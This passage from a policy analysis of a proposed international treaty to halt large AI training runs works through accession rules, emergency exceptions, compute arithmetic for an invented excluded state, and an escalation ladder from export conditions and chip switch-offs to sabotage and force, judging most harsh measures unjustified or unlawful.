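The five-day deadline for replying comes from MIRI, and Scher and colleagues chose it because the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention seemed too slow for AI. The assembly comes from MIRI's earlier version because the later one has no body in which all members vote. Article I would also have to change, because it reserves AI chips for members regardless of what outsiders do.

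The emergency exception in Article XI uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP instead of the treaty's own limit of 10^24 because a state with 40,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^24 in 14 hours. An exception at that level would cover nearly every case, so the 14-day wait would almost never apply. The council would need to lower the 10^26 threshold as algorithms improved.

Under these articles, members would lose some speed and secrecy because they would have to show a panel their evidence, including some gathered by spies. But judging all buyers by the same standards of conduct, rather than by membership, would be easier to defend at the World Trade Organization and would answer much of Pakistan's complaint about closed groups and automatic refusals.

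### How the terms could fail

Each term creates an opportunity for someone to abuse it, so the halting body would need to know what to look for.

| Term | How it could fail | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Open accession | Members stall an unwelcome applicant, as China has stalled India in the nuclear group | A qualified application still open after a year |
| Same limits for all | Powerful members collect exceptions | A public list of every exempt run, by country |
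| Equal treatment | An outsider files false data, or officials turn down honest applicants | Gaps between chips sold and chips declared; refusal rates for outsiders and members |
| Notice | Buyers stockpile before the ban | Orders through third countries during the 12 months |
| Right to be heard | Panels always side with members, or outsiders complain only to gain time | Who wins, and how often the same state repeats a failed complaint |
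| Mildest measure first | Members declare false emergencies, or persist with a measure that does nothing | How often members use the exception; whether the outsider's computing still grows |
| End date | Members renew out of habit, or an outsider waits for the ban to lapse | Renewals without new evidence; chip orders timed for the expiry date |

Smuggling would undermine several of these terms. Victor noted that the ozone treaty made some banned chemicals as valuable as illegal drugs, and American customs officers found importers passing off new chemicals as recycled ones. Certificates would be open to the same kind of fraud, since a certified state might buy chips legitimately and resell them to a holdout. Inspectors would therefore have to count chips in certified states for as long as the embargo lasted.

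Paragraph 5 of the new Article VI has a weakness that its drafters could not fully remove. A state that moved its hospitals to rented chips would free its own chips for training. The panel could end the rental once it found forbidden training, but by then a state with many chips might have finished its run. Members could reasonably accept that risk with a state that owned 100 chips, but should examine a state that owned 10,000 much more closely.

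### An excluded state with 40,000 chips

The test case is an invented state that owns 40,000 H100-equivalents in four government data centres. At busy hours its public services need 24,000 of them to read hospital scans, translate documents and answer questions about tax. Companies rent another 10,000, and the remaining 6,000 are held in reserve. The state asked to join the halt, but several members do not recognise its government and turned it away. It trains nothing above the limits.

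Suppose first that the members cut the state's computing by 90–99%, the range Buterin proposed in *d/acc* for the whole world. The table shows what the state could still do with its remaining chips if they ran at half their rated speed.

| Chips left | Share of busy-hour public need | Time to train with 10^24 FLOP | Time to train with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (no cut) | All | 14 hours | 58 days |
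| 4,000 (90% cut) | 17% | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| 400 (99% cut) | Under 2% | 58 days | 16 years |

Even after a 99% cut, the state could break the treaty's training limit within two months, although its hospitals would have lost nearly all their computing. Under a 90% cut, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in two years if the government gave the run every remaining chip. A cut reduces everything a state can do with its chips. Because a cap on training forbids only one use, the state could respect it and keep all 40,000 chips running for its public.

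How well a cap works depends on inspections. If the government secretly moved 800 chips, or 2% of the total, to a training run, the run would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a month. It would take eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the compute used to train a leading model in late 2026. Finishing within a year would take about 6,400 chips, a sixth of the total. Inspectors could therefore miss a small breach and still have a good chance of catching a dangerous one. They should pay most attention to the 6,000 reserve chips, which could complete the larger run in about 13 months without any loss to public services.

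### Taking that state up the ladder

The next table applies the eight measures on the ladder to the excluded state, on the assumption that it continues to observe the limits.

| Measure | Law | Effect | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell | Lawful under custom, disputed under trade rules | Public services run short in the third year | No |
| Conditions on sales | Lawful if the buyer accepts them | Services continue and inspectors see every cluster | Yes, if members accept the same conditions |
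| Remote switch-off | Lawful only if the sale contract provided for it | Leaves too few chips for the hospitals | Only in an emergency that also stopped members' chips |
| Spying | Satellites lawful, overflights unlawful, hacking disputed | Locates data centres but shows little of what the chips do | Satellites, yes; hacking, only with evidence of cheating |
| Sanctions | Stopping trade mostly lawful, freezing state reserves disputed | Harms the economy without changing any training | No, since the state has nothing to stop |
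| Seizure in transit | Lawful in a member's port, unlawful on a registered ship without the flag state's consent | Blocks replacement chips | Only for smuggled chips |
| Cyber sabotage | Unlawful if it destroys equipment | Shuts down hospital systems | No |
| Armed attack | Unlawful | Kills staff and destroys public services | No |

The embargo in MIRI's original Article VI would do its harm slowly. If chips last five years and the state bought its stock in equal yearly batches, it would lose 8,000 chips a year with no replacements. After two years it would have 24,000, just enough for its public services, with none left for its companies. After three years it would have 16,000, enough to meet only two thirds of its public services' busy-hour need. Yet if the government used all 16,000, it could still finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months, so the embargo would close clinics well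 before it prevented such a run.

Conditions would work better. Scher and colleagues explain that, with 2025 algorithms, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does. Members could therefore sell the state 8,000 replacement chips a year with slow network cables, which would be good for answering patients' questions but poor for large training runs. The state could keep 500 chips with ordinary connections, under inspection. These 500 chips could adapt a downloaded model to a local language in two days, which takes about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, but would need almost 13 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

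The state would have a reason to agree, since it would get replacement chips and keep its services running. It would have to open all four data centres to inspectors, because if they inspected only the new chips, it could use the old ones for training. It would also have to stop its companies from reselling chips to holdouts. Slow cables might not prevent training if researchers found good ways to train over weak connections, so inspectors would also need to check power use and what the chips were running.

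If the state refused these conditions and kept its data centres closed, members could fairly stop selling to it, since they would have offered it the terms they accepted themselves. They would still lack a reason to escalate further, because a closed data centre is weak evidence of a dangerous training run. Many governments keep theirs closed to protect medical records or military secrets. MIRI's draft accommodates its own members' sensitive sites by letting inspectors use more automated checks and make fewer visits, and an outsider could ask for the same arrangement.

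### A holdout in the middle of a run

Suppose a holdout has refused both membership and a certificate, and has given 40,000 H100-equivalents to one laboratory for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The run will take about 58 days. On day 10, satellite images and an engineer who has fled the country convince the members that the run is under way.

Under the new Article XI, members would send the holdout their evidence and demand that it stop. Its reply would be due by day 15, and the 14-day wait would end on day 24. A panel that started work on day 15 would have to report by day 45, 13 days before the run finishes. Members could and should go to the Security Council at the same time, because only the Council could lawfully order the holdout to stop. If a permanent member protected the holdout, members would have to rely on measures that need no authorisation.

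An embargo would be fully justified and, subject to trade treaties, lawful. It would not affect this run, because the holdout already has its chips, but it would limit the next run and the number of people the finished model could serve. The threat of wider trade sanctions might do more, but members would have needed to make it before the run began.

A switch-off agreed at the time of sale is the only mild measure that could stop the run in time. If all 40,000 chips needed weekly permission and members could withhold it from one buyer, the run would halt by about day 31. If only half the chips had the switch, the other 20,000 would finish the run around day 86, giving members about four more weeks to negotiate. Buterin's version would not suit this purpose because it would stop every chip in the world that had the switch, along with the holdout's.

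Sabotage would probably gain less than members hoped. Laboratories regularly save copies of a model during training, so wrecking the cooling system would interrupt the run without erasing the work. The ban on force would apply to both sabotage and bombing the data centre, and bombing would also kill people.

Before considering either, members would have to ask how dangerous the finished model would be. A run of 10^26 FLOP at the start of a halt would produce something like the leading models of late 2026, which the members themselves would still be using. They could hardly justify killing people to stop a holdout from building what they already had, unless they had evidence that this project was more dangerous than their own models. If the holdout started the same run two years later, and its methods had improved sixfold a year, the resulting model would match one trained with 3.6 × 10^27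 FLOP using 2026 methods. It would be more powerful than any model the members had, and their moral case for stopping it would be much stronger. But greater danger would not by itself make a strike lawful, so members who expected such a run would do better to spend those two years getting switches into contracts and seeking an order from the Security Council.
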